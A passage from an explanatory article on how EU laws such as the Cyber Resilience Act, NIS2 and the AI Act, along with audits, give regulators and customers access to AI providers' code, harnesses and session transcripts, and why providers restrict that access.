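The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to covering ordinary software. It sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU, and most of its rules apply from December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. Authorities can ask a manufacturer for the internal documents they need to assess how it designed the product and handles flaws.

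The Act generally doesn't cover software offered only as a service. It does cover server software that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Suppose the company starts selling its billing program to other businesses. If buyers install an app that can't calculate charges without the company's server, the Act covers both the app and the server software that does the calculation. If buyers use the program through a website instead, the Act probably doesn't cover it, even if the server code is identical.

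Another EU law, NIS2, requires many cloud companies to manage security risks and report major incidents, and it lets regulators inspect them. But it mainly covers how the company protects its systems, not whether a particular customer's program works correctly.

| Check | The customer's program | The provider's model or platform | The provider's policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SOC 2 report on the provider** | No | Tests of controls, but not normally a reading of the code | Yes |
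| **Audit under a DORA contract** | Yes, if the bank includes its own code | Systems and documents; source code is uncertain | Yes |
| **European Commission under the AI Act** | No | The model, including source code; the hosting platform less clearly | Yes |
| **Illinois audits from 2028** | No | Perhaps, if the auditor needs to test a claim | Yes |
| **Cyber Resilience Act** | Yes, if somebody sells it as a product | Only server software that a product needs | How the manufacturer handles security flaws |

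### Why providers limit access

The most convincing reason to withhold a machine's full log is other customers' privacy. A provider's machines run code for thousands of businesses, and one machine's log could expose data from several of them. An auditor for one bank has no right to read another bank's invoices. But privacy is no reason to deny customers their own sessions, because providers can already separate those. Anthropic lets companies fetch cloud sessions from Cowork, so privacy can't easily explain why it leaves out cloud sessions from Claude Code. It may simply not have built that part yet.

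Security is also a reasonable concern, because a detailed description of a provider's defenses would help an attacker, and every extra person who can read a transcript could leak it. Anthropic warns that its transcripts don't hide passwords or personal details. But secrecy sometimes keeps information from the wrong people, as when Pluto Security's code could read the six allowed addresses but customers couldn't see them.

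Trade secrecy is the hardest objection to weigh. A harness can give a provider an advantage over its rivals, and some customers are or could become rivals. That is a fair reason not to publish the harness, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a regulator, because the AI Act requires authorities to keep source code and other trade secrets confidential. Banks could make a similar arrangement by appointing one firm to read the relevant code on the provider's premises and report only its findings.

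Such a reader would still need to know which questions to ask. For the wrong refund, giving the company the 30-line program that matched two people called Meyer would be more useful than letting an expert study the harness for a month. That program belongs to the customer, contains no other company's data and reveals none of the provider's secrets, so the provider has little reason to discard or withhold it.
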